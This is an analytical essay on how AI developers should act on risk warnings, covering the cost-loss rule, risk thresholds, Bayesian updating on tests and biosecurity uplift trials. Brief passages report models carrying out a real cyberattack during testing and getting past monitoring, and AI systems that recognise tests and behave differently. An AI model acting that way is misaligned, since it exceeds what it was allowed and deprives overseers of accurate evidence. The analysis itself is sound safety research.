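A time horizon for a single field is closer to a usable warning. CSIS cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported, also in May 2026, that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. A developer can use this trend to decide which specialists to consult, though it doesn't identify an attacker or a target.

### Dangers that nobody has described

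If a warning must come with a threat model, testers will look only for the harms they have imagined. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI models can do so many things in so many settings that nobody can do this for them. A developer that refuses to act without a named actor, harm and route will be best prepared for dangers that resemble past ones.

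The Hugging Face breach seems to support this objection, but OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger and applied its precautions too narrowly. OpenAI was testing what its models could do in cyberattacks, and the models carried out a real one. In April 2025, it had written that models able to get past isolation and monitoring could compromise its control over all its other risks. It required safeguards against misbehaving models for large-scale internal use, but later acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools. Better threat models might have helped here, though they can't help with a harm nobody has thought of.

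One reply is that a jump in a general indicator would trigger an investigation, while specific evidence would trigger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice, in which developers compare a model in training with the pattern of earlier generations. If the model departs sharply from that pattern, they test it more closely, and they tighten security if the tests confirm a problem. A false alarm at the first stage may lead to only a few days of testing. If a developer expects a large jump, it can also look for new threat models before training starts. This answers most of the objection well, but investigators still need some idea of where to look.

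The division is also too strict, because some safeguards work against many harms at once. Protecting a model from theft is worthwhile whether the thief wants help with a virus or a cyberattack. Karnofsky makes a similar argument about AI that can automate AI research. Such a model might lead to many dangers in quick succession, so he suggests preparing for a wide variety of them beforehand, including some that seem speculative. A general indicator can justify broad safeguards like these, while a filter on biology answers needs a specific warning.

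OpenAI now wants to give general indicators a larger role. *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. It favours basing these thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations. For the first threshold, it proposes criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor the model, a safeguard broad enough to suit a measure as general as perplexity.

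Perplexity itself is a weaker choice. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. These faults are tolerable in a measure used to prompt a few days of extra testing, but much less so in one used to decide whether a company may continue training.

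## How probable must the danger be to justify acting?

A recipient who knows exactly what a warning is about must still decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify a response. The probability needed to justify each measure depends on how its drawbacks compare with the harm it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss L, and p is the probability that it happens if nobody does anything. The expected loss is pL, so a 10 per cent chance of losing $100 billion counts as $10 billion. Now suppose a measure costs C and averts a share e of the loss. If e is 0.5, the measure prevents half the damage. Anyone who takes the measure pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The measure is worthwhile if this total is smaller than the expected loss from doing nothing:

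C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, so the condition is:

p > C / (eL)

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. The right-hand side is the action threshold. The table applies the rule to a loss of $100 billion and three measures that would each avert half of that loss. All the figures are illustrative.

| Measure | Cost | C / (eL) | Action threshold |
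|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor users more closely | $200 million | 0.2 / 50 | 0.4% |
| Delay the release by several months | $2.5 billion | 2.5 / 50 | 5% |
| Halt training for a year | $20 billion | 20 / 50 | 40% |

If the testers put the probability at 8 per cent, the developer should monitor users and could justify the delay, but it shouldn't halt training. Each measure has its own threshold, so two executives who argue about whether 8 per cent is "enough" can't settle the matter until they say which measure they mean.

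The thresholds also change once a measure is in place. If monitoring has already halved the loss, a delay that halves the rest averts only $25 billion. The threshold for the delay rises to 10 per cent, so an 8 per cent probability of the danger no longer justifies it. The threshold also depends on e. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, attackers can use that one, and the same delay might avert only 5 per cent of the original loss. Its threshold would then be 50 per cent.

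### From a capability to a probability of harm

To estimate p, a developer needs two numbers: the probability that the model has a dangerous capability, and the probability of harm if it does. A test result can raise or lower the first, but it can't supply p directly, because people may never misuse the capability.

The largest attempt to estimate the second number is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI models reached certain capabilities. These are the median expert's answers:

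| Situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against misuse and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The study connects an indicator to a probability and the probability to an action. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 of those points, or about nine-tenths. Even if the epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the scenario's minimum, that reduction would save 850 lives a year on average.

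Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the annual probability that an attack by an individual or very small group would start an epidemic. He multiplied the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. He then assumed that AI let another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make influenza virus and also helped them plan an attack. This raised the annual probability from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. His 90 per cent range for the higher figure ran from 0.15 to 13 per cent, so the uncertainty was far larger than the increase.

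Righetti put the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion, a year. This figure already allows for the many years in which no attack would succeed, so multiplying it by a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic would count the same probability twice and understate the danger a hundredfold. But a developer can multiply it by the probability that AI has reached the capability. If the measures in the first table each averted half of this annual harm at the same cost per year, their thresholds would still be 0.4, 5 and 40 per cent, but they would refer to the probability that AI has the capability instead of the probability of an epidemic.

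Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the median expert was right about the consequences, the estimated risk should then have risen to about 1.5 per cent. Apparently it did not, because in a later survey of 77 forecasters, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two panels differed and the second question also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that people's forecasts of how a test result would change their minds are a weak basis for a decision.

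The 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of those with only the internet would complete the three main tasks, and 27 per cent of those who also had AI models. In the trial, 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group completed them (about five people), compared with 5.2 per cent of the group with AI models (about four). Of the three groups of forecasters surveyed, superforecasters made the best predictions and virologists the worst.

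After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would estimate if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the median was 0.7 per cent. Even that result would only roughly double their initial median estimate, because an attacker faces many other obstacles.

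### Where the rule strains

The cost-loss rule treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. An insurer with thousands of separate risks can reason this way because its losses average out. A society facing a single catastrophe from which it could never recover has good reason to act at a lower probability than the rule gives, though how much lower is a value judgement.

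If the possible loss is unlimited, the rule stops working. The threshold for action falls to zero, and any chance of disaster, however remote, seems to justify any measure. The same reasoning can then support opposite measures. One person could demand a pause because training might lead to human extinction, and another could oppose it because a pause might let a reckless developer take the lead and build a model that would cause extinction. They can make progress only by comparing the two probabilities, which may be the numbers they know least about.

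A different problem arises when one group pays for the measure and another suffers the harm. Suppose that lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer $5 billion of the $100 billion loss. Society's threshold for the $2.5 billion delay is 5 per cent, but a developer counting only its own losses would calculate a threshold of 2.5 / (0.5 × 5), or 100 per cent, and so would delay only if it were certain of disaster.

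Finally, nobody may be able to estimate the probability well. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers who had estimated the risk that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The middle 90 per cent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Their median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, so the mean would justify a measure with a threshold of 10 per cent, but the median would not. Someone who trusts every researcher equally should use the mean, because the rule depends on expected losses and the high estimates contribute most to them.

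The AI models' estimates were much closer together, with a mean of 10.2 per cent, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because the models learned from similar texts. This is a reason for caution about the method proposed in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which uses AI models as simulated experts alongside human ones. The experts imagine that a certain test task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a given kind of malware. If the simulated experts agree mainly because they resemble one another, they will make the estimate look more certain than it is.

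People can sometimes reach a decision even with poor estimates. If reasonable people's estimates for the illustrative danger run from 1 to 30 per cent, they should all support the $200 million measure and reject the $20 billion one. Their disagreement affects only the decision about the delay.

### Deciding in advance how much risk to accept

A developer could also set a limit on risk before it knows how risky its model is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a *risk threshold*. Unlike a capability threshold, it sets the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. For example, a developer might decide that its model must not raise the annual chance of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

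Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For British nuclear plants, regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

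This differs from the cost-loss rule in two ways. Above the upper limit, the operator can't use the cost of safety as an excuse for inaction. Between the limits, it must take some measures that cost more than the harm they are expected to prevent. If, for illustration, regulators required measures costing up to three times their expected benefit, they would require one with a cost-loss threshold of 5 per cent once the probability of the danger reached about 1.7 per cent. Both differences protect people who face the danger without sharing in the profits.

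Koessler and colleagues see further advantages in risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a developer is less likely to spend money guarding against capabilities that turn out to be harmless. The developer can also measure the risks from biology and cyberattacks in the same units and avoid protecting far more heavily against one than the other. And a developer that has set its limit beforehand can't look at an estimate and then persuade itself that this level of risk is acceptable.

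A company that may release its model only if the estimated risk is below 1 per cent has a strong reason to arrive at 0.9 per cent, and the uncertainty gives it room to do so. The risk is hard to estimate because AI has caused few severe incidents. Companies know most about their models, while governments know more about likely attackers, so no one party has all the relevant information. People also disagree about how much risk to accept. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

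For these reasons, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not as the only basis. A developer would first choose an acceptable level of risk. It would then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and work out at what level of capability the risk would exceed the limit. It would use that level, expert judgement and the model's benefits to set the capability threshold. In daily decisions the developer would rely mainly on capability tests, whose results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. If a risk estimate still exceeded the risk threshold, the developer might have to inform its board or a regulator, or carry out more tests.

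This division of labour is sensible, but if the estimate is wrong, the capability threshold based on it will be wrong too. A developer that relied on the 2025 forecasts might have set its threshold at the virologists' test score. Models passed that score months before the laboratory trial found no clear gain for novices. After the trial, the developer would have needed to loosen its threshold, and people might have suspected it of yielding to commercial pressure.

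Koessler and colleagues also found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave too little attention to how likely that harm was. They warn that the resulting thresholds may be too strict. This is a fair criticism of a threshold that triggers an expensive pause.

### What false alarms cost

Anyone who follows the cost-loss rule will raise many false alarms. If a developer delays a release whenever the probability of danger is above 5 per cent, and most of its warnings concern probabilities between 5 and 10 per cent, more than nine in ten of its delays will turn out to have been unnecessary, though that doesn't make them mistakes. But the rule doesn't account for the possibility that people who have seen many false alarms will ignore the next warning.

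The best evidence on this "cry-wolf" effect comes from the weather. In 2003, 76 per cent of US tornado warnings were false alarms, according to *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on how to measure the accuracy of warnings. The rate varied from place to place, and two economists, Simmons and Sutter, used this variation to study tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with more and fewer false alarms while controlling statistically for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of false alarms went with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much areas typically differ from the average.)

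For an otherwise similar set of tornadoes, that would mean 112 to 129 deaths instead of 100. The effect is large enough to matter, but it doesn't suggest that people stop listening after a few false alarms. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that he saw merit in reducing false alarms even though forecasters might miss more storms or give less notice. Because the study didn't assign false alarms at random, unmeasured differences between the areas it compared could explain part of the result. Other research on how people respond to tornado warnings is mixed, and *False alarms and close calls* questions both the common belief in the effect and the official way of counting false alarms.

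LeClerc and Joslyn ran experiments, which avoided the problem of comparing areas. Participants repeatedly decided whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. They saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation, and the researchers varied how often the recommendation was a false alarm. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common and also when they were very rare, because a system that seldom gives false alarms misses more freezing nights. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

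Unlike the public in a tornado's path, an AI company's leaders can question the testers and inspect the evidence, and they receive only a handful of warnings a year. The size of the tornado effect therefore doesn't transfer directly to them. The finding about probabilities seems more likely to transfer, because an executive who is told "about 8 per cent" has no reason to feel deceived if there turns out to be no danger. If the testers said only that the model was dangerous, the same outcome would damage their credibility.

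### How much evidence is enough?

Some people think the evidence already justifies expensive measures. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued this in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, speaking only for himself. He believes there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He admits that any such figure is a subjective opinion, with no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to support it.

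His case for acting now relies less on that number than on a claim about timing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that risk assessment is probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his point that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour. If he is right, a developer waiting for a clear test result might lose control before getting one. He also fears that slowing down later would be harder, because thieves could steal a powerful model while its developer held it back. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he therefore wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

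Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, although his company, Anthropic, profits from those capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, which makes it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping it too little, partly because society could restart it.

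Grace's argument is the cost-loss rule with a very large L, and it is strong as long as the measure works and the pause is temporary. However, she seems to underestimate C. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean many more deaths, which are also irreversible. That harm isn't tiny, though it may still be worth accepting to avoid losing control of AI.

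Karnofsky (2024) argues in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that developers should hold back the most expensive measures until a model reaches a trigger, such as the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then have to put strong safeguards in place, or accept a delay if it couldn't. People who expect the danger soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can support the same commitment, because the first group expects it to lead to safeguards shortly and the second expects it to require little beyond testing.

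Karnofsky would leave a safety buffer so that developers act before the danger is present, and they would prepare safeguards in the meantime. But the trigger has to be something a developer can observe in time. It shouldn't be a public disaster, for reasons Leicht gives in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. Near misses rarely make headlines, and good safeguards may stop all but the most determined attackers, so the first visible attack could be very large. Investigators might also take months or years to discover that AI was involved.

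The case that the alarms have been premature is clearest in biology. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concludes that the scientific evidence available at the time did not support the popular concerns. It recommends studying the whole chain from obtaining materials to releasing a harmful agent. The best recent support comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the randomised trial with 153 novices. It concludes that the models did not substantially increase novices' ability to complete complex procedures, and that the models' test scores overstated their real usefulness.

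The trial is less reassuring than its headline result suggests. Only nine people completed all three main tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its pooled estimate was that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Novices with AI also seemed more likely to get through the intermediate steps. And the trial tested models from mid-2025, so by late 2026 it offered little evidence about the newest ones.

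Even a sceptic who accepts the lower risk estimates should support cheap precautions. Suppose safeguards reduced the annual chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by only 0.1 percentage points. That would save 100 lives a year on average, worth more than $800 million at the value per death implied by Righetti's figures. This benefit would justify a $200 million measure but not a $20 billion pause. Righetti also favours targeted safeguards in his own, more worrying scenario, and compares them to making seatbelts compulsory instead of banning cars.

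The dispute between Christiano and Karnofsky depends mainly on whether tests would reveal the danger before it was too late. For help with biological weapons, researchers can run trials to see whether novices succeed, so it is reasonable to make the most expensive measures depend on the results. A model with the goal of escaping human control would have a reason to behave well during the test, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence, and waiting for a test result to trigger those measures is riskier. A developer could set the trigger much earlier, or slow down until it has tests that such a model couldn't easily cheat on.

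Christiano still has to show that slowing down would work. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 5 per cent, far below his estimate, could accept enormous losses to avoid it. But if other developers produced the same danger a few months later, one company's pause would reduce the risk very little. The case for accepting such losses therefore depends largely on whether competitors would pause too, and developers can't learn that by testing a model.

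## How far can a test result raise or lower the probability of danger?

A test result can raise or lower a developer's estimate of the probability that its model is dangerous. The size of the change depends on how often the test misses dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones.

### What one result changes

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its new model has a certain dangerous capability. Statisticians call this starting estimate the *prior*. The developer then runs a test that flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. If it did this with 1,000 models, all with the same prior, it could expect these results (the figures are invented):

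| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Clear result | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |
| All models | 50 | 950 | 5% |

An alert therefore raises the probability of danger from 5 to about 17 per cent, and a negative result lowers it to about 1.3 per cent. Most alerts are false even though the test is right four times out of five, because there are 19 safe models for every dangerous one.

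This is a Bayesian update, and it is quicker to calculate with odds. A 5 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. A dangerous model is four times as likely as a safe one to cause an alert (80 per cent against 20), so an alert multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 19, or 4 chances in 23. A clear result is a quarter as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so the odds fall to 1 to 76.

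In the cost-loss example, the action thresholds were 0.4 per cent for monitoring users, 5 per cent for delaying the release and 40 per cent for halting training. The test either raises the probability of danger from 5 per cent to 17 per cent or lowers it to 1.3 per cent. Whatever the result, monitoring is worthwhile and halting training is not. The test affects only the decision about the release. Before the test, the developer had no reason to prefer delaying or releasing, but it should delay at 17 per cent and release at 1.3 per cent. An indicator is worth having only if at least one of its possible results would change a decision.

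The developer can also estimate how much the test is worth. In the earlier example, a delay cost $2.5 billion and averted half of an expected loss of $100 billion. If the developer delayed all 230 flagged models, it would pay $575 billion and avert $2,000 billion of losses from the 40 dangerous ones. The average gain is about $1.4 billion per model tested. If monitoring had already halved the losses, the gain would be about $0.4 billion. By comparison, the laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its researchers (METR, 2026).

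People with different priors would use the same test to make different decisions. Someone who starts with a 0.5 per cent probability of danger would move to 2 per cent after an alert and 0.1 per cent after a clear result, and would use the test only to decide whether to monitor users. Someone who starts at 30 per cent would move to 63 or 10 per cent, and would delay the release whatever the result but use the test to decide whether to halt training. Their estimates would still differ widely after the same alert, even though neither person had made a mistake in reasoning.

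If the two tests make their mistakes independently, a second alert would raise the probability from 17 to 46 per cent, which could justify halting training even for the developer that started at 5 per cent. The second alert would add much less if the tests had the same weakness, and two sets of biology questions may both suffer from poor prompting, for example. METR notes that scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are highly correlated even across different fields.

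Nobody knows a test's error rates, because measuring them would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and no such collection exists. Developers have to estimate the rates from how testers ran the test.

### Why success and failure are not equally informative

If a model completes a dangerous task without having seen the answer, it has the capability. If it fails, it may lack the capability, but it may instead have refused, or the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. A tool it needed, such as a web browser, may have been missing or broken, and an attacker could easily fix that problem. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

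Test results can depend heavily on prompting. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The agents chose the next step, and the researchers graded each choice on 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. However, one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, so testers who saw only the score without hints would have underestimated them.

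Whether that matters depends on the threat model. An experienced biologist might supply the missing sentence automatically, while a novice might not know what to ask. The score without hints may therefore be a fair guide to what a novice would get from the model, but not to what an expert would.

Weak elicitation makes a clear result, one where the test doesn't flag the model, less reassuring. Suppose poor prompting reduces the share of dangerous models that the test flags from 80 to 30 per cent, while it still flags 20 per cent of safe ones. A clear result then lowers the probability of danger from 5 to only 4.4 per cent. A summary for the company's leadership would look the same whether the prompting was good or poor, unless the testers described how hard they had tried to elicit the capability.

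Other faults make a model look more capable than it is, such as test questions that leaked into its training data. Human participants can find the questions too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology problems, and a few participants found the exact questions from two public benchmarks online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. An answer key that accepts wrong answers can also raise a score, although one that rejects right answers lowers it.

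A test's difficulty also affects which result is more informative. The table below uses the same 5 per cent prior for three invented tests.

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Probability after an alert | Probability after a clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy written quiz | 99% | 90% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| The test used above | 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Demanding practical trial | 30% | 1% | 61% | 3.6% |

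Almost every model passes the quiz, so passing barely raises the probability of danger, but a model that fails it is probably harmless. Few models pass the practical trial, so passing it raises the probability of danger a lot, while failing it lowers that probability only slightly.

### What trials with people have found

Trials that compare people working with and without AI avoid some of these problems, because they measure what people achieve with the model.

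OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early example. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. All participants wrote answers to five tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from initial idea to release. Specialists graded the answers for accuracy out of 10, without knowing which participants had used AI.

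GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 points among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain each one. But the trial had only about 25 people in each condition, so it could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI also used a stricter standard for significance because it was making many comparisons. It acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy.

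Refusals may also partly explain the students' smaller gain. OpenAI gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. By a rough automated count, about 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with 1 per cent of the biologists'.

GPT-4 is now far behind current models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but OpenAI's point about method is still important. Researchers usually choose statistical tests that limit the risk of reporting an effect that isn't there. When the effect is a dangerous capability, missing a real one may do much more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI also admitted that it didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous, so even a statistically significant result would not have settled what to do.

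The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* went further by having 153 novices do the laboratory work. The three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in laboratories. The AI group used the leading models with safety filters turned off, but only 5.2 per cent of the group completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

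How reassuring this is depends on the trial's *statistical power*, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if there is one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had much less power than intended. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the share of novices who succeeded from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 per cent.

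These figures can be used for a Bayesian update. Suppose someone had thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. A result that wasn't significant had a 64 per cent chance of occurring if AI doubled the odds, and at least a 95 per cent chance if it made no difference. This person should now put the chance of a doubling at about 40 per cent, down from 50. Someone equally unsure between a tripling and no difference should go from 50 to about 22 per cent. (The calculation uses only whether the result was significant. The AI group did slightly worse, which counts a little further against a gain.)

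The trial is therefore much better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one. The forecasters had good reason to change their minds, because their median prediction, a rise in success from 12 to 27 per cent, would have nearly tripled the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, came to a similar view in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, writing that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

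The other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold gain per task, although its range was wide and the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the results. In the cell task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn this advantage into success, though the trial can't show this.

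Zhang and colleagues reached a very different result with models of the same period. Their 57 novices worked on screen, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. With AI, the novices outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Most of the written results came from just ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI.

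The two trials can both be right because they measured different things. AI helped novices answer questions about biology, but it did not clearly help them complete the laboratory work. A developer should therefore separately estimate the probability that a novice can get the right instructions and the probability that the novice can carry them out.

Novices may also get less from a model than it can offer. On SecureBio's virology test, experts scored 22 per cent on average and novices with AI scored 28 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent without human help. Some of that gap is probably because the novices used older models, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph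 of their work. However, those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task, so more use might not have helped.

### What a 2025 trial says about the models of late 2026

The laboratory trial is less reassuring about newer models if the novices failed because they received bad advice than if they failed because they lacked manual skill. Better AI advice could help a lot with the first problem but would do little for the second.

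*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. It focuses on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a bank of 17. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

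However, many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, of whom 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. They concluded that the failures were partly due to mistakes by the models, including several that 2026 models no longer make. Joe Torres, one of the trial's own researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

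This makes the 2025 result less reassuring about newer models, but 41 per cent probably overstates what good advice would achieve, because the people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory. A novice given correct advice about one step might still fail to complete all three tasks, since producing the virus was also difficult.

Some biologists think people have relied too much on novices' lack of manual skill to prevent misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell task offers some support, because more than half of the novices without AI managed it. But this is a reason to worry about novices in general, not necessarily about AI, because the more novices can do without a model, the less it can add.

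Forecasters who knew the trial's result expected only a small change. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters' median prediction was that 7 per cent of novices with AI would complete the three tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. They may be right, but forecasters had also expected models to take years longer than they did to match teams of virologists. The low LabBench scores are some evidence that even the models of September 2026 would struggle to guide a project, though the one-sentence hints weaken that evidence.

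Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned, describes a newer trial in a different field. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges so that researchers could measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. This trial is more relevant to the cyber threat than any biology trial, but it can't show whether novices could now make a virus. It also ended before the release of the models in use by late 2026.

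The 2025 laboratory trial's result for novices without AI should stay useful for longer than its result for those with AI, because ordinary online resources change more slowly than AI models. METR points out that people had disagreed widely about how much novices could do alone, and that researchers can now compare later trials with this baseline.

### When a developer cannot rule out the danger

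Without a recent trial, a developer may be able to conclude only that it can't rule the danger out. Whether that uncertainty favours release or safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. It would favour release if the developer had to act only on proof of danger. If the developer must act whenever it can't rule the danger out, the uncertainty favours safeguards, and the developer has to show that the model is safe.

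This becomes the usual finding as models improve. Suppose a developer rules out a danger when its probability is below 1 per cent, and has only the easy quiz from the table above. If a weak model fails the quiz, the probability falls to 0.5 per cent and the developer can rule the danger out. When a stronger model passes, the developer cannot rule the danger out, although the probability is 5.5 per cent, almost the same as before the quiz.

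METR describes this happening in biology. Until recently, companies could point to models that did worse than experts on written tests, but models now beat experts on most of them. Better tests can delay the problem. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of these benchmarks' tasks are no longer informative, but that a harder set still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks, which is a reason both for concern and for continuing to use them. Developers are also writing new tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in existing benchmarks may not reflect the ambiguity of real laboratory work.

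There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, because it chooses the tests. If it had to act only when danger was proven, it would benefit from testing badly. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, it can leave out safeguards only if its tests are good enough to justify doing so. Convincing proof of danger might also come only from an attack. OpenAI makes this argument about biology, saying it is unacceptable to wait for an incident before deciding how strong safeguards should be.

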